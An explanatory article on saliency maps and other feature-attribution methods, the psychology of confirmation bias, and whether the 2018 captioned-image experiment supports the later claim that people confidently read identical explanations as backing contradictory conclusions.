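# How people read the same feature-based explanation of an AI prediction as support for opposite conclusions

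## Background: feature-based explanations and confirmation bias

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories: photographs into cats and taxis, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from labelled examples instead of having developers write it by hand. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels. For each new input, the network computes a score for every category and predicts the one with the highest score.

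Nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from a model's many weights, so researchers have built tools that explain single predictions afterwards. A feature-based explanation (or feature attribution) gives each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. A saliency map shows these numbers as highlighting over an image or text. A widely repeated claim is that people given identical explanations of this kind confidently find support in them for contradictory conclusions. The claim goes back to an experiment with captioned images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018).

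### From a class score to a saliency map

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built the simplest kind of saliency map, which shows how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. They began with a model whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S = w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values in the image, w the list of weights and b the constant. In this model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it near any particular image. The weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, w = ∂S/∂I. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative at its pixel's position. For colour images, which have three values per pixel, they kept the largest of the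 three absolute derivatives.

Suppose a bank uses a model with three features to score applicants for the class "will repay". The score is 0.5 × income (in tens of thousands) − 2 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at the current address + 1, and the model predicts repayment when the score is above zero. An applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for ten years.

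| Feature | Value | Derivative | Saliency (absolute derivative) | Value × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Years at address | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The score is 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the model predicts repayment. Missed payments have by far the highest saliency. The missed payment counted against the prediction, but saliency doesn't show this because taking the absolute value removes the sign. The last column multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives a different ranking. Income and missed payments now tie in size, with income adding 2 to the score and missed payments subtracting 2. Both columns describe the model correctly, but saliency measures how much a small change in a feature would move the score, while the last column measures how much the feature's current value contributed to it.

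Several later methods also start from derivatives, and Kim and colleagues contrast them with perturbation methods, which alter the input and check how the output changes. The two kinds of method can give different results if, for example, the bank's model is changed so that income above 30,000 earns no further points. For an applicant earning 40,000, the derivative for income is then zero, even though the applicant would have scored 1.5 points less with no income.

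Integrated gradients addresses this flattening. The method moves in small steps from a baseline input (such as a black image or a row of zeros) to the real one, averages each feature's derivative along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. With a baseline of zeros, income receives 1.5, missed payments −2 and years at the address 1, which add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

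SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their derivative maps. Its main purpose is to reduce the speckle that plain derivative maps of photographs tend to have. If the noise takes income below 30,000 in a fifth of the copies, the averaged derivative is 0.1, while the plain derivative was zero.

Grad-CAM works on the grids of activity inside a late layer of an image network, rather than on pixels. It weights each grid by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part. Stretched to the size of the photograph, the result is a soft blob over a region. The method cannot be used on a bank's table because it needs a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image.

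LIME doesn't use derivatives, so it needs no access to the inside of the model. It produces many altered copies of the input, for example with some words deleted or some patches greyed out, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, giving the most influence to the copies nearest the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. For the bank's capped income rule, LIME would fit one straight line across the bend at the cap, so the explanation would depend on how far the altered copies range from the original.

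SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, using a stand-in value for each feature not yet added. A feature's share is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over every possible order. In the bank's model the order makes no difference, and SHAP gives the same numbers as integrated gradients when the stand-ins are zeros. The order matters when features interact, for example if missed payments counted only against people with low incomes.

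### What readers are supposed to do with the result

A feature-based explanation is meant to let its reader predict the model's output. Someone who knows the derivatives of the bank's original formula can work out that a second missed payment would lower the applicant's score from 2 to 0 and flip the prediction. The explanation is also meant to expose errors. If a map highlights the snow behind a dog instead of the dog, that is a reason to test the classifier on dogs without snow. Finally, it is meant to help people such as doctors and loan officers decide whether to accept a prediction. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, treat this last use as the most important in critical decisions. By their standard, a person with the machine's help should do better than either the person or the machine alone, which is impossible unless the explanation helps the person reject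 wrong predictions.

Feature-based explanations don't work if they misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility, in the definition Jin and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg, is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have one without the other. Jin and colleagues note that researchers often measure plausibility by having people mark the parts of an image they consider important and computing the overlap with the parts the explanation highlights. A developer can increase that overlap without regard to how the model reaches its predictions, and the explanation then looks equally sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong.

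Faithfulness is harder to check because it requires comparing the map with the model rather than with a person's judgement. One test is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes. Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of the trained network, so at least some attractive maps depend little on what the network learned. A map that highlights the right object isn't proof of faithfulness either. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects and got 46.4% error in a localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, without training on object positions. This is a respectable localisation result, but it doesn't show which features of the object affected the score.

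### Confirmation bias

An unfaithful map can therefore mislead a reader. But readers could also draw contradictory conclusions from a faithful map because of confirmation bias, which psychologists had named well before saliency maps existed. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to one's existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis under consideration. He uses the term for something people do unwittingly. Someone with the bias builds a one-sided case, as a barrister does deliberately, but believes that they are weighing the evidence.

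Nickerson distinguishes motivated confirmation bias, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form that appears even when they have no stake in the hypothesis they are testing. Readers of saliency maps will often have no such stake, since few people mind whether a network classified a photographed vehicle by its wheels or its paintwork.

Part of the mechanism he describes is that people often ask only whether an observation fits their hypothesis, without considering how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were false. An observation D supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that D is more probable if H is true than if H is false, which means the likelihood ratio p(D|H)/p(D|not-H) must exceed 1. A wet pavement fits the hypothesis that it rained overnight, but if a sweeper washes the street every morning, the pavement would be wet either way and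 the ratio is close to 1. Some psychologists, including Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, have argued that much of what is called confirmation bias is a failure to make this comparison.

Searching for evidence is different from interpreting it, and the case for bias in search is weaker than its reputation suggests. The standard experiment is Peter Wason's number task of 1960. Participants learn that the triple 2-4-6 fits a secret rule, propose further triples, are told whether each one fits, and try to name the rule. Many guess "numbers increasing by 2" and propose triples such as 6-8-10. Every triple they propose fits, so they grow confident in their guess, but the rule is any increasing numbers. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this habit a positive test strategy: people examine cases where they expect the property to be present.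 Klayman and Ha deny that this is a bias towards confirmation. If the secret rule had been "three even numbers", a participant with the same guess who tried 1-3-5 would have learned immediately that the guess was wrong. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every triple that fits the guess also fits the true rule, and Wason chose the rule so that the strategy would fail. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are a good way to discover one's mistakes in many realistic situations.

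Someone reading a finished saliency map has little searching to do beyond choosing where on the map to look. Most of what could go wrong is in the interpretation, where two people take the same evidence to mean different things.

### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known demonstration of biased interpretation comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They expected people to accept findings they agreed with and criticize findings they disagreed with, so that mixed evidence would push opposing groups further apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure and figures in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, and also repeated the experiment. From 151 Stanford students who answered a survey, the original researchers picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each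 student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that a general preference for one method could not produce the result. After each summary, the students read a fuller account with criticisms and replies, then rated the study on scales from −8 to 8.

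Death penalty supporters found the study with evidence for deterrence better conducted and more convincing, while opponents preferred the study with evidence against it. Guess and Coppock found almost the same pattern in 2014 when they gave slightly updated versions of the same materials to 118 people online.

| Measure | Supporters, original (24) | Opponents, original (24) | Supporters, 2014 (50) | Opponents, 2014 (68) |
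|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, pro-deterrence study minus the other | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |
| Persuasiveness rating, pro-deterrence study minus the other | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.10 | −2.22 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty, both studies combined | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.58 | −3.06 |

In the original data, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported shifting in the same direction after reading only a brief summary of a result, a detail most retellings leave out. The pro-deterrence finding moved supporters by 1.3 and opponents by 0.4 towards the death penalty, and the opposite finding moved them by 0.7 and 0.9 away from it. Their reported shifts diverged only after they read about the methods and criticisms, which gave each side something to argue from.

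Whether anyone's attitude really became more extreme is much less certain. The students reported their own change, and people may be poor judges of that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in reported change on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, do call genuine polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

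Guess and Coppock's main objection to the 1979 experiment is that everyone received the same mixture of evidence, with no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, people in both camps shifted their beliefs in the direction of the evidence. Among people with moderate starting views, each pro-deterrence report raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale and each opposing report lowered it by 0.24, after adjustment for their other characteristics. So the lopsided ratings replicate well, but the polarisation much less so. As Guess and Coppock point out, people can call a study bad and still shift a little towards its conclusion.

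### The video of Hannah

Lord and colleagues selected people who already disagreed, whereas Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, created the disagreement. They showed Princeton students a film of a nine-year-old girl called Hannah and asked them to estimate her grade level in several subjects. Half of the main participants saw her in a run-down city neighbourhood and read on a fact sheet that her parents had manual jobs. The other half saw her in a leafy suburb and read that her father was an attorney and her mother a writer. Within each half, 15 students rated her straight away, and 15 first watched twelve minutes of Hannah answering 25 test questions. The test film was the same for everyone and deliberately inconsistent, in that she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong. Ten more students watched only the test.

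Students who knew only Hannah's background mostly placed her near her actual grade, and the two groups' ratings differed reliably in only one of three subject areas. Among students who had also watched her take the test, ratings differed in all three, and those who believed she was well-off (the high-expectation group) rated her higher. The groups also perceived the same performance differently. The high-expectation group thought the test was harder (grade 4.8, against 3.9) and remembered her answering more of the easy questions correctly (94%, against 79%). Notes from the low-expectation group said she had "difficulty accepting new information", while notes from the high-expectation group said she could apply what she knew to unfamiliar problems.

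A sensible judge might use social background because it does predict school results, but that would produce a gap before the test film as well as after it, and an uninformative film should not widen the gap. The students who did not see the film may have formed the same opinions and kept quiet out of embarrassment, which Darley and Gross tried to prevent by making the answers anonymous. A more serious worry is whether the result replicates. In a 2015 article excerpted on Econlib, the journalist Claire Lehmann writes that two attempts at exact replication failed and that both found the reverse, with people relying on the stereotype when they had nothing else and dropping it once they saw the child perform. Her account is second-hand, but because the original study had only 15 people per group, it is reason enough not to rely on the size of the effect.

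The design is useful even if the finding does not hold up. To show that readers interpret evidence to fit their expectations, an experimenter has to give everyone the same evidence, or at least evidence that differs only in which side it favours, which Ditto (2018) calls matching in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*. The experimenter also has to know what each person expected beforehand, either by asking, as Lord and colleagues did, or by creating the expectation, as Darley and Gross did. Otherwise, two people who disagree about the same film may simply have guessed differently. Darley and Gross add in a footnote that some participants should make a judgement without seeing the evidence, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the others read the evidence in a biased way or did not use it. For a saliency map, this means giving the same map to people whose expectations are known and comparing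 them with people who had the same expectations but saw no map.

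## The 2018 captioned-image experiment and the claim drawn from it

Kim and colleagues had developed a way to explain a network in terms of human concepts such as stripes, and they wanted to test it on networks whose workings they already knew. They then tested saliency maps in the same way by having people read them. They could compare people's readings with the correct answer, but they had not set out to study confirmation bias and had no record of what those people expected.

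### Networks that could read or look

The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. A network could learn to recognise the object, to recognise the word, or to use both. A noise parameter p set how often a random word replaced the correct caption. At p = 0, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". At p = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying some other word, such as "rabbit", and at p = 1 every caption was random. (The paper's one-sentence definition of p has this backwards, as the probability that caption and class agree, but its examples are clear.)

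Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, a network could classify every training picture from the caption alone. With 100% noise, the captions were useless, so the network had to use the object in the picture.

To find out what each network had learned, the researchers tested it on images without captions. Its accuracy should stay about the same if it had relied on the image, but fall sharply if it had relied on the caption, down to about a third if it had used nothing else, since there were three classes. For cabs, all four networks appeared to rely more on the image than on the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, so some networks had relied on the caption and others on the image.

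Kim and colleagues call this an approximated ground truth, and the approximation could matter. Suppose a network gives each class 3 points if its object is in the picture and 5 points if its name is in the caption, then picks the class with the most points. Without captions, it still gets every cab right, because no other class scores any points. The test would therefore count it as relying on the image. But if someone writes "zebra" under a picture of a cab, the network predicts a zebra by 5 points to 3. A person who said that the caption mattered more would be right about this network, but the test would count that answer as wrong.

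The problem is most likely to arise at 0% noise, where picture and caption always agreed during training, so the network could classify correctly using either one. Testing it on pictures with conflicting captions would show which one determines its prediction, but the paper reports no such test. The concept-based method also gave the image more weight for cabs, which supports the ground truth somewhat, but not independently, because the ground truth was used to validate that method.

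### What the 50 workers saw and answered

For the human study, Kim and colleagues hired 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used only the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise and made saliency maps with two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker judged one network in six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and method.

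In each task, a worker saw four pictures with their saliency maps. The worker rated how important the image and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale, then rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale. The 50 workers did six tasks each, which gave 300 answers across twelve conditions (two networks, three classes and two methods). If the workers were divided evenly between the networks, each condition would have 25 answers.

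Workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for 300 independent answers, but it is wider here because each worker gave six answers. The workers were therefore not good at the task, though they may have done slightly better or slightly worse than guessing.

Chance accuracy is 50% only if every worker rated one concept above the other, but a worker could give the image and the caption the same rating. Someone who picked both ratings at random from 1 to 10 would tie 10% of the time and rate the right concept higher only 45% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how it counted ties, so a difference of two percentage points from chance means very little.

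Random guessing is also a low baseline. The image was the right answer for cabs in both networks, and presumably for zebras and cucumbers in the network trained at 100% noise, because the captions were of no use to that network. These cases cover eight of the twelve conditions, so a worker who ignored every map and always answered "image" would have been right at least about 67% of the time, assuming workers were divided evenly among the conditions.

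Kim and colleagues also analysed each condition separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each worker's two ratings by size and checks whether they lean to one side more than chance would explain. In more than half of the conditions, workers either showed no significant preference or favoured the wrong concept. Where workers got the correct answer from one of the two saliency methods' maps, they failed to get it from the other's.

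The paper illustrates this with images of cabs. Workers rated the caption as more important than the image for the network trained at 0% noise, and saw no clear difference between the two for the network trained at 100% noise. The ground truth was that the image mattered more to both networks. However, the test without captions is least conclusive for the 0% network, so the workers may have been less wrong about that network than their score suggests.

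Finally, workers rated a similar share of their right and wrong answers "very confident", so a worker's confidence was little help in telling whether the worker was right. This doesn't show how confident workers were overall, since the share could have been about 10% for both kinds of answer or about 60% for both.

### How the claim grew

The paper concludes that interpreting a network from saliency maps alone "could be misleading". Kim and colleagues put it more bluntly in the slides for their talk at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. One line reads "Humans can't agree" and gives the evidence as "more than 50% no significant consensus".

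The corresponding sentence in the paper covers conditions with no significant preference and conditions where workers significantly preferred the wrong concept. Workers in the second group did have a consensus, so the slide describes shared mistakes as disagreement. According to another line on the same slide, people are very confident even when they are wrong, but the paper's text only compares the shares of very confident answers.

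The best-known wording comes from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which Kim co-wrote. The paper cites the 2018 experiment as showing that people given identical feature-based explanations "confidently find evidence for completely contradicting conclusions". The preceding sentence cites the same experiment as evidence that such explanations are susceptible to confirmation bias.

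The original account of the human study mentions neither confirmation bias nor contradictory conclusions. The word "contradicting" appears elsewhere in the 2018 paper, but it describes a method producing contradictory explanations for two inputs of the same class, not two people reading one explanation differently.

Kim may have known more about the individual answers than the 2018 paper reports, and those answers may well have contained the contradictions that the later sentence describes. But readers can't check this from the published results. Ghorbani and colleagues' human experiments test whether people find automatically extracted concepts coherent and meaningful, and they add no new data on how people read saliency maps.

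Jain (2023), in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, repeats the 2019 sentence almost word for word. Jain changes "completely contradicting" to "contradictory" and cites only the 2018 paper, which doesn't make the claim. In both the 2019 and 2023 papers, the sentence comes just before the case for concept-based explanations. That case doesn't depend on the stronger version, because if people can't tell from a saliency map whether a network used the cab or the caption, that is reason enough to try another kind of explanation.

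Researchers who review the evidence on human readers have been more careful. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, examined 68 user studies of saliency maps. She classes the 2018 result as a misinterpretation of feature relevance, and writes that the maps "do not always enable people to correctly recognise" whether a network used the intended features or something forbidden, such as a caption. She uses the term "confirmation bias" only for other studies. In her summary table, however, she says more bluntly that saliency maps do not support the detection of spurious correlations.

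That entry is too strong as a general statement, as Müller shows elsewhere in the review. She finds the most consistent evidence that saliency maps help when the task is to find a model's bugs and biases. She includes the 2018 experiment in that group, and its result is one of the less favourable.

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) say in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* that empirical research on confirmation bias in explainable AI is scarce. The experiments they cite as finding this bias are a field experiment on risk assessment and two studies in the real estate industry. They also cite the captioned-image paper, but for a different point, the difference between pixels and human concepts.

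### Two ways to score 52%

The 2019 sentence is about disagreement between readers, whereas the 52% figure measures accuracy. When there are only two possible answers, readers who disagree can't all be right, but low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that they disagreed, because they can also choose the same wrong answer.

In each of two hypothetical groups, 25 readers judge the same four maps. In the first group, the readers split almost evenly on every map. In the second, they nearly always agree, but two of the four maps mislead them.

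| | Correct answers, divided readers | Correct answers, agreeing readers |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Map 2 | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Map 3 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Map 4 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| All maps | 52 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Pairs of readers who disagree about a map | 52% | 4% |

Both groups score 52%. Among the divided readers, 13 × 12 = 156 of the 300 possible pairs disagree about each map. Among the agreeing readers, no pairs disagree about the first two maps and 24 disagree about each of the others, or 4% overall. The claim about contradictory conclusions therefore describes the divided readers very well but is almost entirely false of the agreeing readers.

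The same point holds for any number of maps. Let q be the share of readers who get a particular map right, A the average of q over all maps, and V the variance of q, meaning how much it differs from map to map. With many readers, the chance that two of them disagree about a map is 2A(1 − A) − 2V. The pooled figure gives A but not V, so if A is 0.52, disagreement can be anywhere from about 50%, when every map is equally hard, to zero, when all readers get the same maps right and the same maps wrong.

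The tests on separate conditions do give some information about V. If every condition had split the workers evenly, about one significant result in twelve tests would be unsurprising at the usual 5% level. Kim and colleagues describe a preference for the right concept in some conditions and for the wrong one with cabs at 0% noise. This suggests the workers' answers fell somewhere between the two columns of the table. The cab result in particular looks more like a mistake the workers shared than a contradiction between them.

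A preference can be statistically significant even when some workers disagree with it. In a sign test, a simpler relative of the Wilcoxon test that counts only which concept each worker rated higher, 18 out of 25 is enough for significance, and the other seven workers would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Quite possibly, some workers in every condition contradicted others, but the published results don't show how many did or how confident they were.

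### When the ratings show no difference

The lack of a significant preference in some conditions doesn't establish that workers disagreed, although the slide presents those conditions as the best evidence of disagreement. Suppose that four of eight workers rate the image 9 and the caption 2, while the other four do the opposite. The average difference is zero, and the workers have reached contradictory conclusions. If all eight instead rate both concepts 5, the average difference is also zero, but everyone agrees that the maps don't favour either concept, which would be a sensible response to an unclear map.

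The groups were also small. If 60% of all potential workers favoured the image in some condition, a sign test on 25 of them would detect this only about 15% of the time. Some results described on the slide as a lack of consensus could therefore be moderate majorities that a larger study would have found. Publishing the distribution of ratings would help show whether workers were divided or indifferent, because divided workers produce two clusters of differences and indifferent workers produce one around zero.

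### Were the explanations identical?

According to the 2019 sentence, people received identical explanations, but judging by the numbers in the 2018 paper, this can't be true of everyone in a condition. If everyone in a condition had seen the same four maps, the twelve conditions would have needed only 48 maps, but workers rated 120 in total. If the maps were spread evenly, each condition had ten, and each worker saw four of them. Two workers whose sets were drawn at random from the same ten would have 1.6 maps in common on average, and a 1 in 210 chance of seeing the same four.

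A saliency map explains one picture at a time, and a network can rely on the caption more in one picture than in another. Two workers who disagreed about the network may therefore both have described their own four maps correctly. Differences between the workers' maps may not have mattered much, though, since the maps in a condition came from the same network, class and method and may have looked alike.

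The disagreement between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad is even less relevant to the claim. When workers answer correctly from one method's maps and not from the other's, they are responding to different explanations of the same network. At least one method's maps must have misdescribed the network, or people must have misread them. That is a problem for anyone choosing a method, but it doesn't show that two people can read the same map in opposite ways.

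### The expectations nobody measured

Even if workers did contradict each other about identical maps, this would be confirmation bias only if their expectations caused the disagreement. Kim and colleagues don't report asking workers what they expected before they saw the maps, or having a group answer without maps.

The results make some simple versions of the explanation unlikely. If most workers had expected an image classifier to rely on the image and had read every map as confirming this, they would have answered "image" throughout, scored about 67% or more, and not favoured the caption for cabs at 0% noise. If they had all expected the caption to matter, they would have scored about 33% or less.

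A mixture of expectations among the workers could produce 52%. If the image was the right answer in exactly eight conditions, about 28 of the 50 workers would have had to expect the image and the other 22 the caption, and all of them would have had to read every map as confirming what they expected. But those workers would have given the same answer whichever method made the maps. Since every worker saw both methods for each class, the contrast between methods suggests that the maps influenced the answers. The contrast is only suggestive because, with so few workers, one method's result can just reach significance while the other's just misses it. All of the results remain compatible with a weaker bias, in which expectations influence how a worker reads a map but don't determine it.

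Guessing explains much of the data at least as well, without assuming any prior belief about networks. Workers who can't make sense of a map must still give a rating, and if they guess, they will be right about half the time. Their confidence won't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because they have no way to tell which are which. Some may report more confidence than their accuracy justifies, out of habit or because bright highlighting looks decisive. Guessing doesn't explain a shared preference for the wrong concept, but a map that draws the eye to the caption could, and it would mislead people whatever they expected.

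### A direct test

Researchers could test the claim as worded by following the design of the Hannah experiment, with saliency maps instead of the film. They could take four cab maps from one network and tell a random half of the participants that such networks usually rely on objects, and the other half that they usually rely on words. Within each half, some participants would see the maps before answering and others would answer without seeing them. Each possible explanation predicts a different pattern of answers. The invented percentages below show how many people would say the caption mattered more.

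| | Told "objects", no maps | Told "objects", maps | Told "words", no maps | Told "words", maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations shape how people read the maps | 35% | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| People ignore the maps | 35% | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| The maps confuse people into guessing | 35% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Everyone reads the maps as favouring the caption | 35% | 60% | 65% | 85% |

Identical maps increase disagreement between the two groups only in the first row. In the second row, the groups disagree just as much with the maps as without them. The guessers in the third row contradict each other as often as possible, but their answers no longer depend on what they expected.

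A hint from the experimenters might also tell participants which answer the experimenters want. Asking people beforehand what they expect avoids this, but people with different expectations may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about neural networks. It would be best to use both methods. The researchers should also use conflicting captions to establish the right answer, so that they don't count a correct reading as a mistake.

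Supporting the word "confidently" requires counting the pairs in which both people are very confident of opposite answers. If ten people read a map, five on each side, and two on each side are very confident, then 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, but in only 4 are both people very confident. This number can't be calculated from average confidence or from the share of very confident answers among all the right and wrong ones.

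If the workers' answers from 2018 still exist, they could settle part of the question without new participants. They would show how often workers gave opposite ratings to the same maps and how confident those workers were. They might also contain some evidence of the workers' expectations, because each worker judged the same network six times. Someone who expected captions to matter, and read the maps to fit, would tend to answer "caption" in all six tasks. If fifty people guessed at random, only about one or two would give six identical answers. A much larger number would suggest something stable in the workers, though it could be a fixed habit of reading the highlighting rather than a belief about networks.

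## Why one saliency map can fit opposite conclusions

Two people can find support for opposite conclusions in one saliency map only if the map doesn't clearly rule out either. A map gives each pixel a single number, which leaves many questions about the network unanswered. Some methods also produce maps that barely depend on the network, so the map for an image of a cab looks much the same whether the network has learned to recognise cabs or has learned nothing.

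### What the highlighting leaves out

If a saliency map of a cab highlights a wheel, the network might be responding to the round shape, the black rubber or the shadow underneath, which all occupy roughly the same pixels. Someone who believes that the network recognises wheels and someone who believes that it detects dark patches near the road would both take the map as support. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the general point that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell anyone what the network does with that part.

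A map also doesn't show what would happen if someone altered the highlighted region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph that a network classified as a goldfinch. Any one of three regions was enough for the network to predict a goldfinch confidently with the rest of the picture hidden, but two ordinary saliency maps gave no sign of this. This could happen if, for example, the goldfinch score were the larger of the evidence from the head (5 points) and the evidence from the wing (4.9 points). A derivative map would highlight only the head, because a slight change to the wing would not affect the score. A reader might well conclude that the network needs the head, but covering it would lower the score by only 0.1.

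It is unclear how common such pictures are. Shitole and colleagues divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the photographs. But the paper's counts of separate regions conflict. For the same search, one table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per photograph, while another lists only one for 79% of photographs.

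Features absent from the input can matter too. A handwritten 3 looks like an 8 with the left side open, so a network could tell them apart by checking for ink on the left. Integrated gradients can't show this if the digit is white on black and the baseline is a black image. The method multiplies by each pixel's change from the baseline, which is zero for a pixel that is black in both. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out in *A Note about* that such pixels score zero for any network. They make up nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One reader may take the blank area to mean that the network ignored the gap, while another, who knows how the method works, will realise that the map can't show whether it did.

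Finally, a map that highlights one bird's beak doesn't show whether the network relies on beaks in other photographs. Looking at more maps helps only if the method is faithful. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people five photographs of the same kind of bird with their maps and asked whether the maps highlighted similar parts. For the same network, average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.51 with FullGrad, a method that combines derivatives from many layers, and 3.22 with Grad-CAM. A person using FullGrad would probably conclude that the network consistently relied on the same parts of the bird, while a person using Grad-CAM would be much less sure.

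### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A method can't answer any question about a network if its maps don't depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, they computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from output to input. After each step they computed a new map for the same picture. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so its map should have looked very different from the original.

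For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks on them. The networks memorised the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives similar maps for one of these networks and for a network trained on the true labels, its maps don't reflect any real relationship between pictures and labels. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and finding that the explanations stay the same.

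They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including rank correlation. Rank correlation is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Maps after randomising the weights | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain derivative | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more fragmented |
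| Guided Backprop | Hardly changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted plausible parts |
| Integrated gradients and value × derivative | Signs became unrelated, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

Guided Backprop computes derivatives back to the pixels but discards negative values at each layer, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed the test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. The plain derivative and Grad-CAM passed.

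The mixed result for integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the input. Multiplying each pixel of a white digit on a black background by a random number leaves the background at zero and gives the digit a random mixture of positive and negative values. A map of the absolute values still shows a recognisable digit, although the numbers are meaningless. In the same way, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map after randomising several blocks of the network.

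They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those of Guided Backprop. Their analysis of a network with a single layer of filters helps explain why. The derivative at a pixel depends on which nearby filter units are active. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the same pattern of activity repeats, so the derivative stays constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so outlines appear in the map even if the filters are random.

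An outline of the main object is also what most people expect a good explanation to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues warn that "the human observer is at risk of confirmation bias" when interpreting highlighted edges as the reason for a prediction. Their experiments compare maps and don't measure how people read them, so they don't test this warning. The paper does identify how the bias could arise. Someone who expects a network to recognise cabs will take a neat outline of a cab as confirmation, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

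### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly were replying to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That paper reported rank correlations near 1 between the integrated gradients maps of trained and randomised networks on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly argued that the correlations were this high because Adebayo's group had taken absolute values and included the black pixels, which score zero in every map and so make any two maps look alike. In their simulation, two random maps had a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were zero in both.

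Without the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, close to the 0.42 Sundararajan and Taly got by multiplying digits by two sets of random numbers. When they used all the pixels but kept the signs, it dropped to zero. So integrated gradients does depend on what the network has learned, but a picture of absolute values hides much of that dependence. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and that nobody yet knew how viewers would interpret the difference.

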